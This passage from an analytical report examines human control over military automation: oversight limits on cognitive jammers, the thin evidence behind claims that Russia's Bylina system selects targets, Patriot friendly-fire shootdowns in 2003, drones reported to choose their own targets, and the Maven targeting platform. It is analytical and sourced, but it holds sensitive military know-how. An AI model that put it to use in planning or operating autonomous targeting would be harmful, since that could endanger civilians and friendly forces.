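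| Control | Before transmission | During transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to jam | Determines who may order jamming, and under what limits | A headquarters with on-off control can stop the mission |
| Taboo frequencies | Nobody may jam them for any reason, although planners can lift the ban for set periods | Effective only if the jammer checks every change of frequency |
| Protected frequencies | Jammers stay off channels that friendly forces use for an operation | Needs the same check |
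| Guarded frequencies | Staff weigh jamming against the intelligence they gain from an enemy channel | Little use, because jamming may already have ended the collection |
| Cease-jamming order | None | Stops jamming already under way |

The list suits automation quite well because software can check a frequency against it every time, in far less than a millisecond. It also protects people whose receivers the jammer cannot detect, such as pilots using satellite navigation, provided that planners have entered the right frequencies. But the list doesn't settle every case. If a jammer is following an enemy radio that hops onto a protected channel, the jammer must not follow it there, and someone has to have written that rule into the software. A learned waveform might also spill into neighbouring channels even if its centre frequency is allowed.

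The cease order depends on people noticing the problem. Someone has to realise that jamming is making a radio fail, work out whose jammer is responsible, and get a message to its operator. Even if this took only 20 seconds, a jammer that makes one decision per millisecond would make 20,000 more in that time. The message must also get through, and Vedula and colleagues cite a report that aircraft have jammed their own communications equipment. If a jammer blocks the channel for the cease order, the order can't stop it, so planners have good reason to make that channel taboo.

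### Does it matter that jamming is reversible?

The usual argument for lighter oversight of jamming is that its main effects are temporary. US policy also exempts some non-kinetic systems from the senior review that autonomous weapons otherwise need. The argument from temporary effects is strong for a fighter over open sea that jams a missile battery's radar for 20 seconds. The crew may die if the jammer waits for approval, and a mistake would probably blind a radar for less than a minute, with nobody nearby to be harmed.

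The case for letting jammers act without human approval weakens quickly as other people come to depend on the same frequencies. The radio signal recovers when the jamming stops, but harm done in the meantime may be permanent. A friendly air-defence radar that loses its picture for 20 seconds may miss a missile that arrives in that time. Vedula and colleagues warn that interference from one's own side can do as much harm as an opponent's jamming.

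Civil aviation usually has more protection, because an airliner's crew can use other instruments when satellite navigation fails. But an airliner on its final approach covers about 70 metres a second, or 2 kilometres in half a minute, and the crew has to notice the fault and change its plan within that distance. Navigation receivers may also need time to find the satellites again after jamming ends. Jamming can also stop a call from reaching an emergency service, which then has no way to recover it.

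Military planners take these risks seriously, at least at home. The Joint Staff (2011) manual on electronic attack for tests and training in the United States and Canada includes procedures for clearing frequencies in advance and ordering units to stop, and lists offices of the US aviation and communications regulators. In a war zone abroad, a jamming unit may have no such office to call and no reliable list of the frequencies that local ambulances use.

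Automation makes small mistakes add up. If an operator wrongly jams one radio for 30 seconds, the harm is probably slight. If forty aircraft carry the same software and each makes that mistake ten times a day, the total is 200 minutes of misdirected jamming a day. These numbers are invented, but a fault in shared software could appear across a whole fleet at once.

Jamming can also reveal information to an opponent, and this can't be undone. An opponent who records a new technique may find a way to counter it. An enemy unit that discovers someone is jamming its channel may move to another one, and analysts who were monitoring the first channel would lose that intelligence. A cognitive jammer that tries several techniques to see what works could expose several secrets within hours.

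Reversibility is therefore a reasonable basis for letting a jammer transmit without separate approval each time. It is a much weaker reason to relax the limits on frequency, area, time and power, because those limits protect people before any harm begins. Reversibility also makes monitoring more important, because jamming the wrong channel can look like a faulty radio, whereas a missile that hits the wrong building leaves damage that people will ask about. The paramedic a kilometre from the jammer may change the radio's battery and try again. Meanwhile, the drone has lost its link and the software has recorded a success, so the operator has no reason to switch the jammer off.

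## What do electronic warfare command systems decide, and what do they pass to commanders?

A single jammer can respond only to signals that it receives. If an army has thirty jammers in one area, someone has to assign emitters to jammers and keep the jammers from drowning out the army's own radios. Electronic warfare command systems do part of this work. They can send a proposed target to a commander for approval, or send a jamming order directly to a station. Russia's RB-109A Bylina reportedly sends the orders itself, but there is little evidence for the frequent claim that it is an AI that chooses its own targets.

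### What Bylina reportedly does

Bylina is a command post carried on five trucks that does no jamming itself. According to *Видят даже спутники*, on the Russian news site www1.ru, it connects automatically to a higher headquarters, to battalion and company command posts, and to dozens of electronic warfare systems. These include Leer-3, which uses drones to jam mobile phones, and Tirada-2, which jams communications satellites. Thomas (2020) writes in *Russia's Electronic Warfare Force*, a study for the US research organisation MITRE, that Bylina identifies and selects targets within seconds, works out how to suppress them and chooses the stations to do it, without affecting friendly stations.

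Suppose several receivers pick up a radio at an enemy brigade headquarters. On this account, Bylina would label the radio, rule out jammers that are too far away or cover the wrong frequencies, and check whether any of the rest would interfere with a Russian unit nearby. It would then send an order to the best remaining jammer.

### Where the claims come from

Most of the public record on Russia's Bylina system comes from a few statements made in 2017, which The Space Review's *Russia gears up for electronic warfare in space (part 1)* traces to their sources. On 4 April the newspaper Izvestiya reported that the first Bylina would enter service in 2018 and that every electronic warfare unit would have one by 2025. The newspaper said in its headline that the system would "independently find, identify, and suppress" enemy radars, communications and satellites. A yearbook on Russia's electronic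 warfare programme described the system's trucks, a satellite link to the force's national "situation centre", and successful tests in 2016. On 19 September the Defence Ministry announced that it was testing the system for the first time, in the Zapad-2017 exercise.

A week later TASS (2017), the Russian state news agency, quoted an adviser at the manufacturer KRET as saying that Bylina was already in serial production. That is very fast for a system in its first tests, but the adviser may have meant a different system with the same name. TASS described equipment for the shortwave band, and The Space Review found that the name Bylina covers a command system, a shortwave system and a satellite jammer. According to Thomas's entry, Bylina operates in the shortwave band and also selects radars and satellites, which mostly use far higher frequencies. The entry, or the Russian web article it cites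 for both points, may therefore have merged descriptions of two systems.

| Claim | Earliest known source | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A command post on five trucks, linked to a national centre and able to work with many kinds of jammer | Electronic warfare yearbook, 2017 | Fairly good. Court records also name a contractor and date the Bylina contract to November 2011 |
| The army tried it in an exercise | Defence Ministry, September 2017 | Fair. The ministry would know, but also had reason to advertise the system |
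| It classifies targets, chooses how to suppress them and issues orders | Izvestiya, April 2017 | Weak to fair. A press report, with no published test |
| Operators only need to monitor it | Izvestiya, through a translated repost | Weak |
| Serial production has begun | KRET adviser, September 2017 | Weak for the command system, because the adviser may have meant the shortwave one |
| It makes jamming 40–50% more effective | Experts in the Russian press, April 2020 | Very weak. Nobody explained what they had measured |

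Later Western accounts add little. Chatham House (2021) attributes its description to news reports. McDermott (2020) reports in *Russia's Armed Forces Test and Refine Electronic Warfare Capability* that the system needs no operator involvement, in a paragraph that cites a Russian television channel's website. Both make the same claim as Thomas, but all three relied on the Russian press, so their agreement does not independently confirm it.

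Thomas warns that Russian reports sometimes overstate what electronic warfare systems can do. In April 2017 Izvestiya said the Zaslon-REB system created a protective "dome" over military forces. The next day another Russian newspaper called the system's capabilities extremely limited because it covered only small facilities. In 2018 Izvestiya described the Divnomorye jammer in much the same terms as Bylina, as fully automated and able to identify targets and choose countermeasures independently. The similar wording may be stock praise for new equipment.

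The manufacturer's claims were more modest. Army Recognition's *Russia tests new-generation of electronic warfare command posts* (2017) reports a statement from Ruselectronics, the company that www1.ru credits with Bylina, that new brigade-level command posts would improve units' capabilities by 20–30% and perform "many tasks" automatically. The statement does not name Bylina, but it probably describes the same system or a closely related one. The "many tasks" could include plotting emitters on a map but not selecting targets, which an officer would still do.

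### Has Russia used it in Ukraine?

On 28 July 2018, international ceasefire monitors' drone spotted four Russian electronic warfare systems near Chornukhyne, in eastern Ukraine, and the monitors identified one as Bylina. DFRLab's *#MinskMonitor* considered this an important discovery but could not tell how they had recognised the system, since almost no photographs of it were public. The monitors were independent but could make mistakes. In 2019 they reported a Tirada-2 that later analysis found was more likely a different jammer.

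The next report, LB.ua's *Defence Forces first hit Russian Bylina electronic warfare system* (January 2024), credited a Ukrainian unit called Shadow with the first strike on a Bylina, citing a Telegram channel that had posted a video. UAS Vision's *Russian AI Drone-Killer Destroyed in Ukraine by a Drone* placed the strike in Donetsk. Both describe the same strike, so they count as one piece of evidence.

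Russia has probably taken at least one Bylina to Ukraine, but it is unclear whether the system works as advertised there. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes jamming by Russia's own forces as a chronic problem for its drone units. Developers have responded by giving Groza, a program that Russian troops use to direct artillery, a way to reserve frequencies. This would be odd if Bylina were coordinating most Russian jammers and keeping them off friendly channels. There may be too few Bylinas, or they may not control the small jammers near the front. A video of a burning truck can't show whether either explanation is right or who was approving the jamming orders.

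### What is left for the officer?

The public descriptions of Bylina don't explain what its operators see or must approve. They are consistent with three arrangements. Suppose that at 10:00 the system has found twelve enemy transmitters and worked out how to jam them, and at 10:07 a thirteenth starts transmitting.

| Officer's role | What happens to the first twelve | What happens to the thirteenth | Degree of autonomy |
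|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms each target | Bylina jams only those the officer confirms | Nothing until the officer confirms it | Human in the loop for every target |
| Approves a plan | Jamming starts once the officer approves the plan | Depends on whether the plan lists transmitters or describes a type | In the loop for the plan, possibly not for later targets |
| Only supervises | Jamming starts unless the officer stops it | The same | Human on the loop |

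Chatham House calls Bylina an "automated decision-support system", which suggests that an officer decides, but the same passage describes the system selecting targets and issuing orders, which goes beyond decision support. The idea that officers only supervise comes mainly from the Russian press. *The Russian Army will receive a new automated complex of the REB* (2018), a translated repost of the Izvestiya story, says operators need only learn to "monitor" incoming data and watch the situation. It also says Bylina works "almost" without their help, which implies that they still have some part in its operation.

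The best argument for plan approval comes from a 2017 article by a Russian officer, O. G. Nikitin, which Thomas summarises. Nikitin wanted software to prepare one or more versions of a plan matching jammers to targets and present them to the electronic warfare chief. CSIS finds the same preference across Russian military writing, in which AI forecasts and recommends while the commander remains responsible for the decision. Neither source describes how Bylina works.

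Speed is another reason not to require an officer to confirm every target. If Bylina controls thirty stations and each gets a new order once a minute, an officer who confirms every order has two seconds for each. The officer could approve orders in groups, but that is close to approving a plan.

Plan approval is therefore the most plausible reading, though the evidence is indirect. Such approval can allow very different degrees of autonomy. If the plan lists twelve transmitters, jamming a thirteenth needs a new decision. If it authorises jamming of "enemy command radios in this sector", the officer has approved a class of target, and the software decides which transmitters belong to it.

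Bylina may also have more than one mode. Belarus is developing a comparable control station called Ross, which directs jammers against communications and satellite navigation. According to Reform.news' *State Military Industry Committee Introduces AI Into Electronic Warfare Systems*, the developer's parent agency says Ross will have both automated and non-automated control. If Bylina has both, an officer might confirm each target on a quiet day and only supervise the system during an attack.

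### Nominations go up and orders go down

A commander uses a target nomination to decide whether to permit action against an emitter, so the nomination ought to include the reasons for doubt. A jamming order specifies what a station should transmit, in which direction, at what power and for how long. The station's crew can carry it out without knowing how sure anyone was about the target.

A Russian official could truthfully say, as evidence of human control, that soldiers operate every station under Bylina's command. But if the order gives only a frequency and a direction, those soldiers may notice that the frequency is on a protected list, but they cannot tell that a civilian ambulance dispatcher has been misidentified as an enemy headquarters. Only someone who sees the evidence behind the order can catch that mistake, and if Bylina sends orders without a nomination, there may be no such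 person.

Nominations and jamming orders also fail differently. If a nomination is lost, nobody jams the target. If a station loses its link after being ordered to jam until further notice, it keeps jamming. An order to jam for 60 seconds expires, and the command system has to renew it if the target still matters.

### American planning tools

The US Army has described a much smaller role for AI. Raven Claw is an electronic warfare battle management system that lets soldiers see and manage what their sensors detect. In *Artificial Intelligence improves Soldiers' electronic warfare user interface*, Jones-Bonbrest (2019) writes that the Army was sending prototype equipment to units in Europe until it could field longer-term systems, including the Electronic Warfare Planning and Management Tool. The main difficulty was clutter, because three or four more groups of signals could appear while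 an operator worked out what one group meant.

The Army therefore tested an AI program that ranks incoming signals by importance and lets soldiers filter out the less important ones. It judges signals partly by how their sources move and behave over time. An Army official said it could recognise unimportant signals "with extreme accuracy", but gave no figure. Early trials reportedly cut the time needed to build a picture of the area. The program was a prototype in 2019, so it is weak evidence of what soldiers use now.

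Like a ranking, a filter affects target selection. Suppose there are 2,000 signals, of which 20 are hostile, and the filter hides 95% of the harmless ones and 5% of the hostile ones. The operator sees 118 signals, including 19 hostile ones. That is a very good trade for an overloaded operator, but the hidden hostile signal will never be nominated as a target unless someone looks through the signals the filter hid.

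An older US Navy project came closer to what Bylina reportedly does. Navy SBIR, a programme that funds research by small companies, sought software that would let one operator "manage and generate jamming assignments" across several platforms. The Navy still called this decision support, and an operator who generates an assignment with the software's help does make a decision, though perhaps quickly.

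In 2026 the Air Force Research Laboratory widened the problem by asking companies for software that plans jamming, cyber operations, information operations and strikes together. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AFRL broadens AI research to integrate electronic warfare, cyber, and kinetic battle* describes three projects under the same research call, which would give software quite different powers:

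- **The joint planner** would generate courses of action that combine jamming, cyber operations and strikes.
- **Air RAID**, a battle management assistant, would rank threats and recommend which weapon to use against which target.
- **The Autonomous Aerial Mission Manager** would reassign missions among uncrewed aircraft when they lose contact with headquarters or when some of them are shot down.

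The first two projects produce proposals for people to consider. The third acts when it cannot consult headquarters, so any human decision about the new assignments must come earlier. The call describes research goals and is not evidence that any of the software works.

Planning electronic warfare and strikes together can stop one staff from jamming a radar that another wants to listen to, or bombing one that a short burst of jamming would have dealt with. It also makes it easy to replace jamming with a strike. If a jammer becomes unavailable, a planner that optimises the use of resources might change "jam this radar" to "strike this radar". The target is the same, but the evidence that justified 90 seconds of jamming may be far too weak to justify a missile strike. Such a change should go back to the commander as a new nomination.

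The laboratory plans to judge the joint planner by its planning speed, its use of resources, and whether its plans beat those that separate staffs produce. These are sensible measures of a planner, but they don't show whether a commander can tell a good plan from a bad one.

### What a commander needs in a nomination

A commander can judge a nomination only if it contains enough to argue with. For an air-defence radar, six items would do most of the work:

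| Item | Example | The mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Two ground receivers and one aircraft | Counting one sensor's report three times |
| Age | Last transmission 10 minutes ago | Attacking a place the radar has left |
| Confidence | 67% likely to be this type, allowing for how common it is here | Reading a software match score as a probability |
| Location error | Half of such fixes fall within 200 metres, 95% within about 415 | Assuming that the radar must be inside the smaller circle |
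| Alternative identities | 25% an older military radar, 8% a civilian weather radar | Treating every possible error as equally harmful |
| Recommended action | Jam for 90 seconds from station 4, or keep listening | Approving a target without knowing what will happen to it |

Several of these items mean little on their own. A radar located within a 200-metre circle, for example, could be 5 kilometres away ten minutes later if it is mounted on a truck. A display that shows the circle without the time would badly mislead the commander.

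How a commander should act on a confidence score also depends on what else the target might be. Two nominations might each have a 70% chance of being the right radar. If the other 30% is the chance that it is an older enemy radar, which the commander would also be willing to attack, the decision is fairly easy. If it is the chance that it is a civilian airport's radar, the nomination should probably go back for another look, even though the score is the same.

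Agreement between reports is persuasive, so it matters whether their sources are independent. If two receivers each mislabel a signal 10% of the time, independently of each other, both will be wrong about 1% of the time. But if they share a threat library and the entry for that signal is wrong, they will make the same mistake, and the second report adds almost no evidence. The articles about Bylina are not independent either, so their agreement also adds little.

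The recommended action should come with at least one real alternative, and the best alternative is often to wait. If the commander can only approve or reject a nomination, rejecting it looks like letting the enemy go. If the commander can also choose to keep listening for five minutes, they can ask for better evidence without giving up the target.

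## Which weapons select targets without a further human decision?

Weapons that find and attack their own targets, without giving a commander the chance to approve or refuse each one, have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for radars and dives into them, could do this by the early 1990s, and US Patriot air-defence batteries fired in automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War. Claims about newer drones that pick targets with cameras and AI are much harder to check.

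### Harpy and the anti-radiation missile

Anti-radiation weapons home on a radar's transmissions. With a missile such as the American HARM, the crew usually chooses a radar that the aircraft's receiver has detected, and the missile then follows the signal to its source. If the operators switch the radar off in time, the missile loses the signal and may land far from it.

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) says that operators can launch its Harpy weapon without knowing where the target is. Harpy then patrols an assigned area and attacks any hostile radar that switches on nearby, according to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*. It has only a radar seeker, so it can identify a radar as hostile only by matching its signal to criteria that people stored before launch. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls the weapon "fully autonomous", and it arguably is by the US definition.

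If a radar's crew switches it off, Harpy can wait for it to come back on. A crew that keeps the radar off for Harpy's whole patrol cannot use it to detect the attacking aircraft, so Harpy has protected them without hitting anything.

Britain's ALARM missile could climb, open a parachute and wait on the way down for a radar to start transmitting, so the distinction between missile and drone does not fully explain the difference between the two weapons.

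| Weapon | What people select | What the weapon selects |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, fired at a radar the crew has chosen | One emitter | Nothing, if the seeker stays on that radar |
| ALARM, waiting under its parachute | A class of emitters, a small area and a few minutes | Which radar to hit |
| Harpy | A class of emitters, a larger area and a longer patrol | Which radar to hit, and when |

The longer a weapon patrols, the more likely it is to encounter a radar that its seeker would wrongly accept as a target. Suppose that such a radar switches on in the area once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one appears within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/10), which is about 0.25% for a missile that flies for 90 seconds and 33% for a drone that patrols for four hours. The rate is invented, but the drone is far more exposed to this mistake even if its seeker is just as good.

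There is a reasonable case for letting a weapon select radars by class, because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, whereas many civilian trucks look like military ones. But matching a signal to a class of radar does not establish which army owns the radar, and a radar seeker cannot detect a house next to the target.

IAI also sells a smaller version that adds a camera and a heat sensor. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises automatic search and attack against "stationary and moving targets of all types", including ones that transmit nothing. This much broader range of targets removes most of the protection that comes from attacking only radars. IAI offers the drone with both a "Fully Autonomous" mode and a man-in-the-loop mode, so whether a person must decide on each target depends on the mode.

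### Patriot's three friendly-fire incidents

A person can also pick the wrong emitter. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US F-16 pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at a radar about 30 miles south of Najaf. The radar belonged to an American Patriot battery and had locked on to the jet. Fox News, citing the US military, reported that the missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. An expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* thought the pilot had done the right thing because the battery was apparently preparing to shoot.

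Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the same campaign, killing three people. These incidents are the best public evidence on supervised automation because several official bodies investigated them.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on the system, the later part as a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory. It describes two modes, with the operator in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

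Late on 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

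According to FlightGlobal, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide while monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Ministry of Defence summary concludes that if the crew had waited, the aircraft would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The inquiry found many contributing causes, most of which were in place before that minute began:

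- **The criteria were too broad.** Programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the weapons Iraq was known to have. A Tornado descending to land fitted them.
- **Identification failed on both sides.** The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.
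- **The battery was poorly connected.** Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, so its crew could not see the wider air picture.

US Central Command also investigated, and found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The finding seems fair to the crew, but it reflects badly on the rules, because the people who wrote the criteria had unknowingly allowed a friendly jet on its way home to count as a target.

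According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile. A person made the final decision, relying on a wrong label, so it would be misleading to describe this as a machine firing on its own.

**The F/A-18.** After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley reports that they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. On 2 April the system displayed a false track of an incoming ballistic missile, which investigators later attributed to radar interference.

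The officer directing the battle from the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for a launch. But the software was still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. As the interceptor approached the place where the ballistic missile should have been, it switched on its seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

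Central Command's account differs. According to the summary in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, and the centre then ordered the launch. The matching reports made all three "increasingly confident". Another news report on the findings, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, quotes the investigators as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's version.

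The accounts disagree about whether anyone intended to fire, but in both, no one decided to attack an F/A-18. If Hawley is right, the interceptor's seeker made the final selection. Commanders had added the standby rule to give people another decision before launch, but it turned an order to get ready into an order to fire. A simple change, such as requiring a separate "fire" command after the launchers became ready, would probably have prevented this.

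### Why so few errors were still too many

The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating procedure in 2003 as "largely automatic", a design that suits heavy missile attacks. But in the Iraq campaign, Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft.

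If there were three million such observations and the software wrongly labelled one in a million as a missile, it would report three friendly aircraft as missiles alongside nine real missiles. A quarter of its missile warnings would then be false. A crew told that the software is right 99.9999% of the time would not know that its warnings were this unreliable. By Hawley's count, two of the 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign hit friendly aircraft.

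The automation did work as designed against ballistic missiles. None of the nine caused any damage, and the board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. Patriot's automatic mode borrowed its logic from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing is friendly and one missed warhead could do enormous damage. Patriot used much the same logic in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Hawley still supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks, which would overwhelm operators.

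The clearest change after the second shootdown was that the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. It still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017. This would have prevented a repeat, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask for permission, so it also largely removed Patriot from the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out how much damage the restriction would have allowed.

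The Army also added satellite radios to connect battalions with higher headquarters and improved the software that classifies aircraft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. Crews began to train on cases like those of 2003 and to question the system's labels. But Hawley reports that training did not get much longer, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests whenever something unexpected happened. The Defense Science Board had recommended more operator oversight and control, but Hawley's experience suggests that these achieve little unless operators have the time and skill to exercise them.

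Later friendly-fire cases are weaker evidence about automation. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet during attacks by Yemen's Houthi forces, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that suspicion fell on at least one Kuwaiti fighter rather than a Patriot.

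### Kargu-2, V2U and the strike in Zaporizhzhia

News reports often say that a drone "chose its own target". This could mean that its software can choose targets, that its users allow it to, or that it did so in a particular attack. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others.

The Kargu-2 is a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. A 2021 United Nations report said that Libyan government forces had used it against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. According to Just Security, STM disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's strikes.

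Autonomous target selection in Libya is possible but unproven without recordings or the drone's settings. The missing data link doesn't establish whether the drone selected its own target. It could have searched for a convoy and attacked it by itself, or it could have lost contact and continued towards a truck its operator had already selected. STM's statement doesn't establish this either, because a company can describe how it intends people to use a drone but may not know what a militia did with it.

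The evidence on Russia's V2U is a little better. Ukrainian intelligence described it in 2025 as an autonomous attack drone, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. In September 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said the V2U and a new version of the Molniya drone were autonomous, according to the Russian state outlet RT (2026). He also said that Russian systems could recognise soldiers by their weapons, and that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in this technology.

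The statement is more credible because officials don't usually like to admit that an enemy is ahead. But an adviser may also want to persuade allies to pay for Ukraine's own AI drones, and RT has a strong motive to repeat praise of Russian weapons. These statements are fair evidence of what the V2U can do, but they don't establish how often Russian units let it select targets, or whether it selected its own target in any specific attack.

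The most important evidence from 2026 comes from a strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, when a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station hit a wall and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian military investigators examined wreckage from this attack and several others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the wreckage contained an Nvidia computer module with unencrypted object-recognition software that the investigators could read.

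Readable software is much better evidence than a brochure or an official's statement, because an engineer can see what kinds of object it detects and whether it needs an operator's confirmation before attacking. But the software might have several modes, and an operator might have picked out the petrol station before the drone lost contact. A flight log with the state of the radio link and the moment of target lock would settle this. The investigators work for one side in the war, and no independent laboratory has publicly confirmed their conclusion. This is still the strongest public case of a recent drone selecting its own target in combat.

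| Weapon | Can it select a target? | Do its users allow this? | Has it done so in combat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Yes, according to its maker | Yes, this is how it is meant to work | Its maker claims success in combat but gives no details of individual attacks |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Yes | Yes, in 1991 and 2003 | Yes. In the F/A-18 case, the accounts differ on whether an officer meant to fire |
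| Kargu-2 | Disputed | Its maker says an operator carries out each strike | Unproven |
| V2U | Probably, according to Ukrainian officials | Not publicly known | Reported, without a documented public case |
| Drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike | Probably, judging by the wreckage | Yes, according to Ukrainian investigators | Plausible, but only one side has examined the evidence |

Reports also confuse flying without an operator with selecting a target. In September 2026 a headline on the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026) said that Ukraine had entrusted strikes on Russia to AI. The story, based on unnamed Russian security sources, said that Ukrainian drones often fly deep into Russia without an operator's control. A drone can fly this way and still attack only the oil refinery that a planner chose the day before.

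### What a weapon does when it loses its link

Because jamming can cut a drone off from its operator, it gives designers a strong reason to make drones more autonomous. Horowitz cites the war in Ukraine as evidence that armies need AI-enabled weapons for this reason. Designers have three main options for a weapon whose link fails:

- **Abort.** The weapon returns, lands or destroys itself safely.
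- **Continue to the approved target.** Software on board guides the weapon to the object that a person has already selected. Some versions of the American Switchblade 600 can do this, according to Just Security.
- **Search for another target.** The weapon looks for anything that fits its stored criteria and attacks what it finds.

Only the last of these involves selecting a new target. When a weapon continues to an approved target, software takes over the steering, but the target is still the one a person chose. That choice can become outdated, and without a communications link nobody can call off the attack.

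Suppose an army launches 100 drones, and operators select a vehicle for each one by video. Jamming then cuts the link to 60 of them during the last kilometre. If those 60 abort, 40 attacks go ahead. If they continue, and the software keeps track of the vehicle in 80% of cases, another 48 go ahead, for a total of 88. Letting the remaining 12 search for new targets could add at most 12 attacks. In this case, the army gets most of the benefit of autonomy without letting the drones select targets.

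The calculation changes if the jamming reaches further out and cuts the same 60 links ten kilometres from the front, before the operators have seen any vehicles. Those drones then have no approved target to continue to. If they abort, 40 attacks still go ahead, but letting them search for targets themselves could now add up to 60 more. An army facing this kind of jamming is much more tempted to let its drones choose their targets.

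A weapon sent against a fixed target usually doesn't have to select the target itself. A planner can approve a bridge before launch, and the drone can find it by comparing its camera images with stored ones. Tomahawk cruise missiles already did this in the 1980s. The Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026), a Ukrainian research group, reports that Russia already uses drones and missiles that navigate without satellites and keep homing after they lose contact. It cites Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that some also search for and choose their own targets. The claim about navigation and homing is easier to believe, because the technology is older and the task is simpler.

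As with the scattering tanks, a drone that loses sight of its target may find a different one. If a truck disappears behind trees and a similar one comes out five seconds later, it is almost certainly the same truck, so the operator's selection still holds. If the drone finds a similar truck after two minutes, it may well have picked a new target, though a manufacturer might also call this "reacquiring the target".

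## How much do AI targeting platforms choose before a person approves?

AI targeting platforms search large amounts of data for possible targets and show some of them to a person who can order a strike. They do this at a headquarters before the strike, whereas a drone that searches for its own target chooses it in flight. The best-known platforms are the US military's Maven Smart System and Israel's Gospel and Lavender. Both militaries say that a person makes the final decision, but the software may already have removed most of the alternatives by then.

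### Maven, step by step

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to search drone video, because analysts couldn't watch all of it. It led to the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir. CSIS has pieced together how the system works from public demonstrations, company documents and reporting by Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the project.

The platform first gathers data. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Computer-vision models search the images and mark possible targets with yellow boxes. An analyst then checks the labels, a step CSIS describes as "quick and straightforward".

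The software ranks aircraft and weapons for a strike, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* adds that the ranking accounts for which munitions suit the target and where friendly troops are. The same software can transmit the order, as it did in a 2020 test with a rocket launcher, and the user can then watch the result on video.

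The military hasn't published exactly what its approving officers see, so the last column below is an inference from how the steps fit together.

| Step | What the software does | What people do | What the approving officer may never see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Combines sources on one map | Decide which sources to connect | Anything from a source that nobody connected |
| Detection | Marks objects that the models recognise | Search some images themselves | Objects that the models missed |
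| Validation | Presents labels for checking | Accept or reject each label | Rejected detections, and doubts that the analyst didn't record |
| Target management | Stores and sorts candidates | Set priorities | Candidates far down the list |
| Strike options | Ranks aircraft and weapons | Pick one | Options that the algorithm left out, perhaps including waiting |
| Order | Sends the instructions | Authorise the strike | Whether the crew has information that contradicts the target |
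| Assessment | Collects images of the result | Judge the damage | Harm outside the camera's view |

Detection is probably the most important filter, because an analyst can reject a box around a school bus, but no box alerts them to an object the models missed. If the models miss a parked ambulance beside a missile launcher, everyone later in the process may judge the strike on the launcher alone.

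### What language models add

In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson explains that language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision, rather than finding targets through computer vision. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts develop possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first language model in Maven, though the Pentagon has been replacing it since a contract dispute in early 2026.

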